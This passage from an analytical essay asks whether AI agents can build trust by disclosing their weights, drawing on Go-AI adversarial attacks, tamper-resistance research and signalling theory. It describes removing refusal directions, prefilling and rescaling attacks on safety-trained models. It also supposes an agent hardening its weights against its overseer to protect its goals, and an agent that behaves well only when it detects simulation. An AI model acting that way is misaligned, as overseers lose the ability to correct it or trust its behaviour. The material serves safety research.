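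A new adversary trained against the protected version found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo usually rated its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture. Training this "cyclic" attack took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but it still lost most games to the adversary. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, where Wang and colleagues consider KataGo much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97% of games. At 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, it lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary was a poor player that lost to human amateurs, so being much more capable than a rival doesn't protect an agent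 if the rival has practised against a copy of it.

The adversary only needed to run KataGo's network on any position as often as it liked, without access to the weights or gradients. A recipient of an agent's weights can do this too, and so can a customer of a hosted agent that returns the same outputs and doesn't limit queries. The results therefore show the value of unlimited practice, and disclosing the weights is one way to provide it.

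Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it hadn't practised against. Human players did much better. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's games. Playing without computer help, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time, once after giving it a nine-stone head start. He also beat Leela Zero, and other people used the attack against several more programs, including the closed-source FineArt. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could learn a weakness from an open system and use it on a closed one, as is sometimes possible with adversarial inputs.

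### Attempts to fix the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games. But after further training against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They attacked later versions of KataGo that had trained on many more cyclic positions. They trained the 2022 network through nine rounds in which attacker and defender improved in turn. Finally, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's architecture. None of the defences stopped newly trained adversaries.

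| Target | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| 2022 network after nine rounds | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack exploited a new weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason and so lost a much larger fight. Training the adversary took 6% of the computation used to train its target. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

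The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the work, reports that the cyclic adversary trained against the December 2023 network won 27% of games at 65,536 visits, down from 65% at 4,096. An adversary trained from an early starting point against the network from the nine rounds won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The success rates in the table come from different adversaries with different amounts of training, so they don't show that KataGo became weaker between December 2023 and May 2024.

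In the nine-round experiment, the defender quickly learned to beat each known attack, usually winning more than 95% of games against it. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. An agent preparing to disclose its weights would also have to find its weaknesses before it could fix them, and the recipient would have as long as it liked to find the ones the agent missed.

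The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024. A later paper, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, reports that a network combining transformer layers with the kind KataGo uses resisted the cyclic adversary better than a network without transformer layers. But that adversary had practised against KataGo, so the test doesn't show how well the mixed network would resist an opponent that had practised against the mixed network itself.

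Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go might be an unusually bad case. But Tseng and colleagues had expected Go to be a good place to build a robust program, because the best programs are far better than humans and an opponent has few legal moves. A language-model agent, by contrast, accepts almost any text. Playing a whole negotiation against a copy would be a longer version of the trial-and-error attacks that Nasr and colleagues ran, though success in a negotiation is harder to score than a game of Go.

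### What a copy leaves out

KataGo is easy to practise against partly because it does the same thing every time. It doesn't remember earlier games, so the same trick can beat it repeatedly. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep updating a program while opponents look for weaknesses. An agent that remembered losing money to a seller might likewise refuse a similar offer, and someone practising against a copy of its old weights wouldn't see this.

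The missing memory and instructions also make simulation less accurate. Kovařík and colleagues (2023) assume that simulation captures every part of the simulated player, and list this as a limitation. KataGo comes close to meeting the assumption because nearly everything it uses to choose a move is on the board. A purchasing agent may pay one price when its owner is short of stock and another when the warehouse is full, and someone who has only the weights can't tell which situation the owner is in.

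A recipient that doesn't know the original agent's instructions and memories can partly make up for this by guessing. It knows its own offer and messages to the agent, so it could run the copy with, say, 100 invented sets of instructions and memories. If the copy pays its bill in every run, the recipient has some evidence that the original will too. If the highest price the copy accepts ranges from 70 to 98, the recipient has learned little about the original's limit. The guesses can also miss an instruction that matters, such as the evil role that changed the preferences of the model Gilg and colleagues studied.

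An agent may also behave differently if it can tell it is in a simulation. Kovařík and colleagues assume that it either can't tell or can't act on the knowledge, and they expect this to become harder to ensure as situations get more complicated and agents more capable. In the trust game, cooperation can fail even if the AI, Bobble, recognises simulations only occasionally. Suppose Bobble recognises one simulation in five, behaves well in those, and steals once Alice trusts it. Even if she simulates every time, planning to steal earns Bobble an average of a fifth of 150, or 30, which is more than the 25 it gets for cooperating. If Bobble recognises more than one simulation in six, it does better by stealing however often Alice simulates, so she should walk out.

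Most things that make an agent harder to predict protect it in a contest but also make it harder to trust. An agent could try to be both protected and trusted by keeping its price limit in private memory and its habit of paying bills in its weights. However, that memory could also hold an instruction not to pay. The recipient of the weights can't read the memory, but it can give its copy of the agent such an instruction and see whether the copy obeys.

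## Hardening the weights and restricting inspection

An agent can try to reduce the risks of disclosing its weights in two ways. It can change the weights beforehand so that copies are hard to modify, or it can let the recipient inspect them without handing over a copy. Hardening only helps against modification. A recipient can still use a hardened copy to compute adversarial inputs, find the highest price the agent will pay, or train an opponent, because none of these requires changing the weights. If the exposure itself convinces a recipient, both measures would make disclosure less convincing.

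### Training a model to resist tampering

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Tamper-resistant training tries to make the model keep refusing after someone else has trained it further. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two such methods, TAR and SEAM, in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*.

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, trains a model against simulated attacks. The developer makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes it for a few steps on harmful answers and measures how harmful it has become. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage, and repeats this hundreds of times. Ordinary safety training lowers a loss L(θ), where θ is the weights, while TAR lowers L(attack(θ)), the loss after the simulated attack. A second loss term keeps the model's behaviour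 on harmless text close to what it was.

SEAM trains a model so that teaching it to give harmful answers ruins its performance on ordinary tasks. It does this by making the gradient for learning harmful answers point in the opposite direction to the gradient for ordinary tasks. Suppose a model has two weights, the harmful gradient is (2, 1) and the ordinary one is (−2, −1). An attacker who takes a step of size 0.1 against the harmful gradient changes the weights by (−0.2, −0.1). This lowers the loss on harmful answers by about 0.5 but raises the loss on ordinary tasks by the same amount.

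### Attacks on hardened models

Both methods defend against further training, so Kuo and colleagues attacked without further training. One attack used the projection method to remove the direction for refusal from the weights themselves. The other, prefilling, starts the model's reply with a few words in an agreeable tone and lets the model continue. Anyone who runs their own copy can do either. The table gives the share of harmful requests that an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model answered before and after the projection.

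| Set of harmful requests | Ordinary safety training | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

Kuo and colleagues summarise their results as a rise from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The TAR model on HarmBench doesn't fit this summary, because it already answered 29% of the requests before the attack. For that case they also report two figures for the projection, 33% and 77%, from what they describe as the same search, so it is unclear how well TAR held up. Prefilling alone did much less at this size, raising SEAM's rate on BeaverTails from 2% to 6%.

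These success rates favor the attacker, since a request counted as answered if any of 96 versions of the projection worked. Using only the version that did best on practice requests, the attack still got past SEAM 58% of the time on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench, but only 8% on HarmBench. With the best five versions, it succeeded at least 69% of the time on all three.

Hardening also reduced the models' ability. The ordinary model correctly answered 68% of the questions on a general-knowledge test, the SEAM model 63%, and the TAR model, which resisted best, 47%.

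Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern when attackers could retrain the models. A version of Llama 3 published by TAR's inventors reached a worst harmfulness score of 0.76 after tampering, against 0.88 for the ordinary model. Before tampering, it scored about 18% on a hard general-knowledge test, against 45% for the ordinary model. The team then applied seven defences to three models. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' general-knowledge scores to between 7% and 9% and still left them highly harmful after an attack. Four others barely changed the harmfulness of two of the models.

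Some of the defences did better against a weak attack of at most 64 training steps, with only 2% harmful examples in the data. After the team tuned its settings, a method called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, though another model's score fell only to 0.41. Hardening may therefore help somewhat when an honest recipient trains a copy on data with a few harmful examples in it, but it did very little to stop deliberate attackers.

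According to Casper and colleagues' review of open-weight models, the inventors of such defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. In independent tests, however, the best defences have lasted several hundred training steps.

A natural response is to train the model against more kinds of attack. Kuo and colleagues did this with the projection method, removing the refusal direction during training and teaching the model to stay safe without it. The best combination they tried paired this with TAR on the 8-billion-weight Llama model, but it only cut the success rate of the projection from 83% to 67% and that of harmful fine-tuning from 50% to 43%. (The rates in the table come from a different setup.) Kuo and colleagues think the underlying problem is that these defences suppress harmful answers but leave the knowledge behind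 them in the weights.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Data filtering avoids this by keeping the model from learning the knowledge in the first place. Before training begins, the developer removes texts on a dangerous subject, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious. An attacker who strips the refusals from such a model should still be unable to get that knowledge from it.

According to Casper and colleagues, filtering training data works best for whole fields of science and less well for narrower topics or simple tendencies such as toxicity. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computation of the training that followed, but it also removed many harmless documents. A filtered model may still be able to use dangerous information that someone gives it. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-weight model without texts related to biological weapons and found that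 it could answer questions on the subject when given a suitable textbook or paper.

Filtering training data suits some agents much better than others. A purchasing agent doesn't need to know about pathogens, so its developer loses little by leaving them out. But it can't do its job without knowing about prices, contracts and persuasion, the knowledge a rival would want to turn against it. The agent also can't filter its own training data once training is over.

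O'Brien's filtered model had also seemed hard to tamper with, because it relearned the missing biology more slowly than an unfiltered one. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that much of this difference came from how the weights happened to be scaled.

A model with two weights shows how this is possible. Suppose its output is a × b, with a = 1 and b = 1. Changing the weights to a = 10 and b = 0.1 leaves the output at 1. The gradient of the output is b with respect to a, and a with respect to b, so a training step moves the output in proportion to a² + b². That is 2 for the original weights and about 100 for the rescaled ones. The rescaled model therefore learns about fifty times as fast, even though the two models behave identically and contain the same information.

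The same trick works on large language models. Their attention layers multiply two groups of numbers, called queries and keys, so multiplying the query weights by 8 and dividing the key weights by 8 leaves every output unchanged. The change takes one pass over those weights and no training. Rosati and colleagues rescaled O'Brien's models in this way, then trained them on questions about biology relevant to weapons.

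| Model | Training steps to reach 60% on the training questions | Score on new questions after 293 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 60% |
| Filtered | 150 | 45% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 54% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 43% |

Rescaling removed the filtered model's advantage on the training questions and cut its deficit on new ones from 15 points to 6. Slowing down the unfiltered model made it look more resistant than the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had been trained on all the dangerous texts. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no tamper resistance. The remaining 6 points leave some doubt, since they ran each test only three times and the results varied by several points.

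Their mathematical argument is more general. A certificate of tamper resistance would guarantee that an attacker needs at least a certain number of training steps. If that guarantee depended only on how much harmful information the weights contain, it would have to hold for every rescaled version of the model, including the one that learns fastest. They also construct a model that gives the same output for every input, so its output reveals nothing about the right answers. An earlier layer still contains the features needed to find those answers, and in one case a single training step restores the ability. A recipient who shows that a model currently contains no trace of some knowledge has therefore not shown that the model would be slow to learn it.

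### Protecting one part of the model

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, propose leaving most of the weights open to further training and protecting a small part. They add a fixed layer near the model's output that blocks the gradient whenever an example resembles known harmful ones, so the layers before it learn nothing from that example. An adapter after the fixed layer reverses its effect on the model's answers. In six tests, harmful fine-tuning left the model's rate of harmful answers close to its starting level.

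The result holds only if the attacker leaves the protected part alone. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker with one graphics processor and about 100 harmful examples. They exclude attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected part because, they argue, such attacks require far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That seems doubtful for a recipient who has the whole file. The adapter is there to cancel the layer, so deleting both leaves nearly the original model, which can be trained as before. To prevent this, the developer would have to encrypt the protected part or keep it on its own machine, and the recipient would then no longer have full white-box access.

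### What hardening costs the attacker and the overseer

Casper and colleagues say that with enough fine-tuning on enough data, an attacker can undo the safeguards of any model. A defence can only make this more expensive. They estimate that even if a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, the attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. That is perhaps a hundred times what Qi and colleagues paid to strip GPT-3.5 Turbo of its safeguards in 2023, but it would not deter anyone with a deal worth thousands at stake. Finding suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle for some attackers, though Casper and colleagues say nobody knows how big.

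If hardening did work, it could also obstruct people with a right to change the model. Suppose safety training teaches a purchasing agent to refuse anything connected with explosives, so it refuses to order fertiliser for a farm. Its developer would correct this by training it to fulfil requests that it now refuses. Hardening with TAR or SEAM may not distinguish this correction from an attack, in which case the correction would either have little effect or damage the agent's other abilities. Such mistaken refusals do happen. When Kuo and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to withstand the projection, the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 0% to 11%.

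A developer can guard against this by keeping a private copy of the unhardened weights and making corrections to that copy. An overseer has no such copy if the agent hardened itself. An agent that wants to protect its goals, as Omohundro expects, could harden its weights against the overseer as well as thieves. Anyone who inspected the hardened weights would have trouble telling which of the two the agent meant to keep out.

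### The trade-off between transparency and security

Restricting inspection raises a problem that arms negotiators have faced for a century. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to limit weapons, even when both sides would save money, because inspectors who can confirm that a military base holds no banned missiles also learn how to attack the base. Fear of cheating is not enough to explain the lack of agreements, they argue, because a state can remove that doubt by letting inspectors in.

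In their model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. Let τ be the chance that monitoring catches an attempt to arm in a given period, and λ the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period. Success is visible to everyone. The attempt costs k, and a successful one brings a gain of G. If the monitor learns of it either way, the deal ends and the cheat loses S, the most that the deal can offer as a reward for compliance. Ignoring the discounting of future payoffs, the state will keep its word if

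[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

With λ = 10%, G = 600, k = 10 and S = 100, the temptation on the right-hand side is 50. The chance of losing the reward must therefore be at least 50%, so τ must be at least 44%. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

Inspection must also be safe for the monitored state, because more access makes an attack more profitable for the monitor, and at some point it would rather attack than keep the deal. Suppose peace is worth 1,000 to the two states together, and the monitored state could get 300 by shutting the inspectors out and arming. The deal can't give the monitor more than 700. If attacking is worth 600 + 150τ to the monitor, the monitored state can safely allow any access τ up to 67%, and a deal between 44% and 67% suits both sides. If each bit of access reveals more, and attacking is worth 600 + 400τ, the limit falls to 25%. No safe level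 of inspection then reveals enough, so there is no deal.

Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspection revealed nothing useful for an attack, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat and even if the inspection was imperfect.

Their account of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows how negotiators can move from no deal to a deal. The treaty eliminated a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. Satellites could easily miss their mobile launchers, so the two sides needed inspections. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, believing the inspectors would study its other weapons, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for access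 to only one missile factory. It also devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders, meanwhile, had come to think that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it. Both governments accepted that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

Handing over an agent's weights is a poor arrangement by this standard because it exposes the agent to every white-box attack and still leaves the recipient unsure how the agent will behave in new situations. The agent would be better off with something like the missile sensor, which reveals only the information the recipient asked for.

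Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to agreements between states to monitor AI training. He proposes that monitoring should have "filterability", meaning that the inspected side can separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He thinks no one has yet proven that this is achievable against a hostile state.

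Narrow answers can still add up to a lot of information. Daley warns that a series of harmless-looking reports about a laboratory's use of computers might reveal the rhythm of its experiments. A seller could likewise work out the highest price an agent would pay if the agent let it run any yes-or-no test. If that price is a whole number from 1 to 100, the seller can ask whether the agent would pay 50, then 75 or 25 depending on the answer, and know the exact figure after at most seven tests. The parties therefore have to agree on which questions the seller may ask as well as the form of the answers.

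### Supervised access

The simplest way to restrict inspection is to keep the weights on a host's machine while auditors test the model, an arrangement that Casper, Kolt and colleagues proposed as de facto white-box access. The host can also record the tests and limit their number. This adds little overhead to running the model and works for models of any size.

An inspector who can examine the weights only in sessions controlled by the host can still leave with an attack. A string of 20 tokens that makes the agent approve a payment would fit on a slip of paper, and an inspector who can compute gradients can find one in a session. The host would have to check what the inspector takes away and perhaps forbid computing gradients, which would weaken the inspection. It would also have to limit queries, since the opponent that beat KataGo had to run KataGo's network many times to learn how.

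The agent and the recipient both have to trust the host. If the agent's developer is the host, the recipient can't be sure it is testing the real model. If the recipient is the host, the agent has in effect handed over its weights.

A developer can also split the model, giving the recipient some of the layers and running the rest on its own servers. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part when it is small, at least in the small models researchers have tested. They don't know how much harder this would be in a large model. Splitting also slows a language model down, because the two machines must exchange messages for every token it produces.

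### Secure hardware

Secure hardware could take over part of the host's job. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't inspect, then sign an attestation like the one used in attested training. An agent and a seller could agree on a test program, such as one that offers the agent 1,000 deals and counts how often it pays. The agent would send its encrypted weights to the sealed area. The seller would get the count and a signed attestation that the agreed program had produced it from weights with a particular hash.

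The running original could sign its messages with the same kind of hardware, which would show that it still runs the weights that passed the test.

Companies already sell processors that can run large models in this way, so size is less of an obstacle than trust. Both parties rely on the manufacturer, and the protection is weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. TEE.fail, an attack published in 2025 by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the keys that current server processors use to sign attestations. With those keys, an agent's owner could forge a perfect test result. Putting the machine in a neutral data centre would help, but the parties would again have to trust a host.

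Casper and colleagues discuss a stricter use called hardware locking, in which a published model runs only on approved secure processors. They think the special equipment would be too expensive for many developers and that the approach would suit niche uses at best.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and his friend says that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or not as he likes, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If she could see no difference, she would guess right half the time, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he is convinced that the balls differ in colour, but he still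 doesn't know which one is red.

Cryptographers can build such proofs for any calculation, including running a neural network. The agent would publish a hash of its weights, then prove that the model with that hash gives particular answers to the seller's test questions, without showing the seller any weights. It could attach a similar proof to each later message to show that the same model wrote it. Nobody would have to trust a host or a chip manufacturer.

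The agent would need a lot of computation to do this. Haochen Sun and colleagues reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes, while the run itself takes an ordinary server a fraction of a second. Proving how a model was trained is harder. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) needed 15 minutes to prove a single training step of an image classifier with 10 million weights, and training a large language model takes many thousands of far bigger steps. Faster methods may have appeared since, but an agent could probably prove only its answers to a few dozen test questions, not everything it does.

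Homomorphic encryption, a related technique, lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A developer could release an encrypted model that anyone could run, but only on inputs the developer had encrypted, so recipients would need the developer's cooperation for every use. Casper and colleagues say that current systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is thousands of times larger.

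Even a proof that took little compute would cover only the model's replies to the questions in the test. An inspector with the weights can also follow up a strange answer by trying variations, looking at the activations and computing an attack. An agent that knows the test questions in advance can train itself to pass them. The seller can prevent this by choosing the questions after the agent has published its hash.

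No proof can settle how much remaining doubt to accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not findings from seismology. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspecting.

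### Disclosure on conditions

In these arrangements, both sides limit what the recipient learns. An agent could instead reveal everything, but only to a recipient that has committed not to misuse it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows when this works but ordinary disclosure fails.

In their example, two countries dispute a territory. Country 1 proposes how to divide it, and if Country 2 refuses, they fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is weak or strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 could make a sneak attack on either place, whether or not there is a war, but it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Inspectors who came to judge the army's strength would also find the weak point.

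Suppose the territory is worth 100 and war costs each side 10. Country 2 would win 30% of the time if weak and 70% if strong, so a weak Country 2 accepts any offer of at least 20 and a strong one accepts only 60 or more. Country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that Country 2 is strong. If Country 1 offers 60, it keeps 40 for certain. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 if Country 2 is weak and fights a war worth 20 to it if Country 2 is strong, for an average of 68. So it offers 20, and if Country 2 is strong, they fight a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

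Now suppose that when a sneak attack hits the right place, Country 1 gains 10 and Country 2 loses 15. The table shows what each side gets when Country 2 is strong.

| What a strong Country 2 does | Result | Country 1 gets | Country 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals nothing | War | 20 | 60 |
| Admits inspectors with no conditions | Offer of 60, then a sneak attack | 50 | 45 |
| Admits inspectors only if Country 1 is committed to a fair offer and no attack | Offer of 70 | 30 | 70 |

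A strong Country 2 won't open itself up unconditionally, because it would end up with 45 instead of 60. So the war happens even though Country 2 could have proved its strength at any time. With conditional disclosure, both countries do better than in the war. Country 1's commitment alone would not be enough, because a weak Country 2 would then claim to be strong in order to get 70. The deal therefore needs both a commitment from Country 1, which learns the secret, and proof from Country 2, which has it.

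DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that if players can make their disclosures and actions depend on each other's commitments, they can reach any outcome that gives each player at least what it could get while the others were punishing it. Such outcomes include the efficient ones, in which no player could do better without another doing worse. If a player deviates, the others punish it and tell it nothing.

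To put this into practice, each agent has to predict what the other's program will do while the other does the same. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program simulates the other program, and discloses and cooperates only if the other would. Since the other program may also be simulating it, the simulations could continue forever. To prevent this, each program has a small probability ε of disclosing and cooperating without checking, and a shared source of random numbers makes the programs do this together. The programs have no access to their depth in the chain of simulations, so they can't disclose and cooperate only when simulated.

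Cooperating without checking, with probability ε, lets others gain a little by cheating. If the largest possible payoff is u, the gain from deviating is at most u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1). With u = 100, that is about 2 for ε = 1% and about 11 for ε = 5%. A smaller ε is safer, but the programs have to run longer chains of checks before they stop.

An agent that shows its program to the other side may reveal its secrets before any condition has been met. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for the agent's strategy separate from its private information, so that it can show the code without revealing the information. That would be hard for an agent whose strategy and knowledge are spread through the same billions of weights.

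Their other suggestion is a sealed box. Each agent puts a copy of itself inside, and the copies read each other's full code and tell the originals only what each agent's commitments allow. If a copy tries to pass on anything else, the box deletes everything inside. Secure hardware could in principle serve as such a box, though its existing weaknesses would remain. The copies could also bring their memories and instructions, which a recipient who has only the weights never sees.

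DiGiovanni and Clifton present all this as an ideal that no current AI system or human institution meets. For neural networks, the hardest part may be reading an agent's commitments, which could be implicit in its weights. Two agents that different companies had trained separately might be unable to recognise each other's commitments unless the companies had planned for it.

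## Whether exposure is what makes disclosure convincing

A seller can infer that an agent is honest from its willingness to risk handing over its weights only if that risk would harm a dishonest agent more than being trusted could benefit it. The inference therefore depends on which agents bear the risk.

### When a cost separates two types

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer can tell good workers from bad ones before hiring them. In his example, some workers produce 1 for the employer and the others produce 2. The employer can't see which kind an applicant is, but can see how much education the applicant has. Spence assumes that education doesn't make anyone more productive, and that y units of it cost the less productive workers y and the others y/2.

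Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who got the education would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 paid without it. A more productive worker would be left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more. Only the more productive workers study, so the employer's guess is right. Economists call this a separating outcome. If education cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice, which is called a pooling outcome, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

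In this example, any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the workers, so an employer may demand more than it needs. Signalling can also leave everybody worse off. If half the workers belong to each group, an employer that couldn't tell them apart would pay everyone 1.5, which is more than either group ends up with when the requirement is 1.5 units.

The same condition applies to a purchasing agent that offers its weights to a seller. Call the agent trustworthy if it will pay for the goods, and a cheat if it plans to take them without paying. Let V be what being trusted is worth to an agent and C what disclosure costs it. Disclosure separates the two if

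V > C for the trustworthy agent, and V < C for the cheat

The numbers below are illustrative. Being trusted is worth 10 to the trustworthy agent and 14 to the cheat, because the cheat gets the goods without giving anything in return.

| Cost of disclosure | Trustworthy agent is left with | Cheat is left with | Who discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to each | 7 | 11 | Both |
| 3 to each, plus 1 to the trustworthy agent and 12 to the cheat | 6 | −1 | Only the trustworthy agent |
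| 3 to each, plus 8 to the trustworthy agent and 0 to the cheat | −1 | 11 | Only the cheat |

When the honest agent and the cheat both disclose, the seller learns nothing from the offer and keeps its earlier beliefs. A situation where only the cheat discloses can't last, because sellers would learn to distrust agents that offer their weights, and the cheat would then gain nothing by offering them.

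Making the shared loss bigger doesn't help either. If each agent lost 12 by disclosing, the trustworthy one would drop out and the cheat would still gain 2. In a trust problem the dishonest party often has more to gain from being believed, so a large sacrifice that falls equally on everyone can drive out the trustworthy agents.

### Which exposures fall on whom

Adversarial inputs work the same way on both agents. A hidden sentence that triggers a second payment works whether or not the agent meant to make the first one. This exposure corresponds to the 3 that each agent pays.

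Being predicted mostly hurts an agent that would cheat. If the seller runs a copy of the agent through a test that catches six cheats in seven, a cheat has a six-in-seven chance of losing the 14 it hoped to gain, an average loss of 12. A trustworthy agent passes, but the seller may learn the highest price it would pay, which here costs it 1.

Exposure to goal correction works in a similar way, as long as the recipient can change the running original. An overseer with write access could train out a plan to cheat. A cheat would count that as a loss, for the reasons Omohundro gives, but an agent that already shares the overseer's goals would lose nothing. In an ordinary deal, a seller with read access can edit only its own copy, so this exposure does little to distinguish honest agents from cheats. It also affects honest agents with unusual goals, such as one that pays every bill on time and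 cares only about planting trees.

The harm that copies without safeguards do to strangers is a loss only to an agent that cares about it. The 8 in the table represents this loss.

Anyone who receives the whole file can do all of these things except correct the original. The well-meaning agent then loses 3 + 1 + 8 = 12, more than the 10 it would gain, and the cheat loses 3 + 12 = 15, more than its 14, so neither discloses. An agent that pays its debts but is indifferent to strangers does disclose, since it loses only 4. That agent would satisfy a seller who cares only about being paid, but not the people whom the altered copies might harm.

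### Honest signals that cost nothing

Biologists have argued about a similar question since 1975, when Amotz Zahavi proposed the Handicap Principle, which holds that animals' signals are honest because they burden the animal that produces them. Only a strong peacock, for example, can manage with a big train. If the same were true of agents, disclosure would convince the seller because it hurts the agent.

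Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, reviewed the idea's history and judged it wrong. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, then showed mathematically that an honest signal can have any cost to the honest signaller, and can even benefit it. The signal stays honest because faking it would leave a cheat worse off. In the illustration, disclosure could cost the trustworthy agent 4, cost it nothing or earn it 2, and would still separate the types as long as it cost the cheat more than 14.

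Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested this with 196 students in Budapest. Each signaller was secretly of high or low quality and chose between a weak and a strong signal. A receiver then decided whether to give the signaller a resource worth 1,200 forints. The receiver succeeded either by giving it to a high-quality signaller or by withholding it from a low-quality one. The researchers varied two things separately:

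| What varied | Versions |
|---|---|
| Extra cost of the strong signal over the weak one | Nothing for either type; 1,500 for both; 1,500 for low quality and 200 for high quality |
| What a high-quality signaller paid for the strong signal | 100; nothing; minus 100, meaning that it received 100 |

The reliability of the signals depended much more on the extra cost than on the amount that high-quality signallers paid. When the extra cost differed between the types, students signalled very honestly even if the strong signal earned money for the high-quality signallers. Those high-quality signallers still gave something up, because the weak signal would have earned them 300 instead of 100. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an honest signaller needn't end up poorer, but not the claim that it can choose its signal without any sacrifice.

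In some models, honest signalling does require a large sacrifice. In the Sir Philip Sidney game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith devised, a child signals how needy it is, and completely honest communication is stable only if signalling substantially lowers the child's own chance of survival. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* compares this with hybrid equilibria, in which the signal is partly reliable.

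Disclosure could also produce a hybrid outcome, in which some cheats disclose. Suppose that disclosure costs a trustworthy agent 4 and a cheat only 7, that half of all agents are cheats, and that the seller gains 5 by trusting a trustworthy agent and loses 10 by trusting a cheat. If every trustworthy agent and half the cheats disclose, two out of three disclosing agents are trustworthy, and the seller breaks even by trusting them. If the seller trusts a random half of the disclosing agents, a cheat that discloses gains 7 on average, which equals its cost, so it has no reason to disclose more or less often. A trustworthy agent gains 5 on average, which exceeds its cost of 4, so it still discloses. Trustworthy agents then make up two thirds of those that disclose, compared with half of all agents, which helps the seller but leaves it with doubts.

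### Building trust in stages

Rival states face a version of this problem when each fears that the other is hostile. Kydd (2000) concluded in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for cooperation.

Sceptics reply that the right risk may not exist. A gesture that is dangerous enough to be convincing may be too dangerous for a benign state to make, and one that is safe enough may be easy for a hostile state to copy. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, call this the "Goldilocks problem" and describe Kydd's answer, which is to start with something smaller. The two states play the same game twice, with lower stakes the first time. The payoffs at full stakes are:

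| Outcome for a state | If it is benign | If it is hostile |
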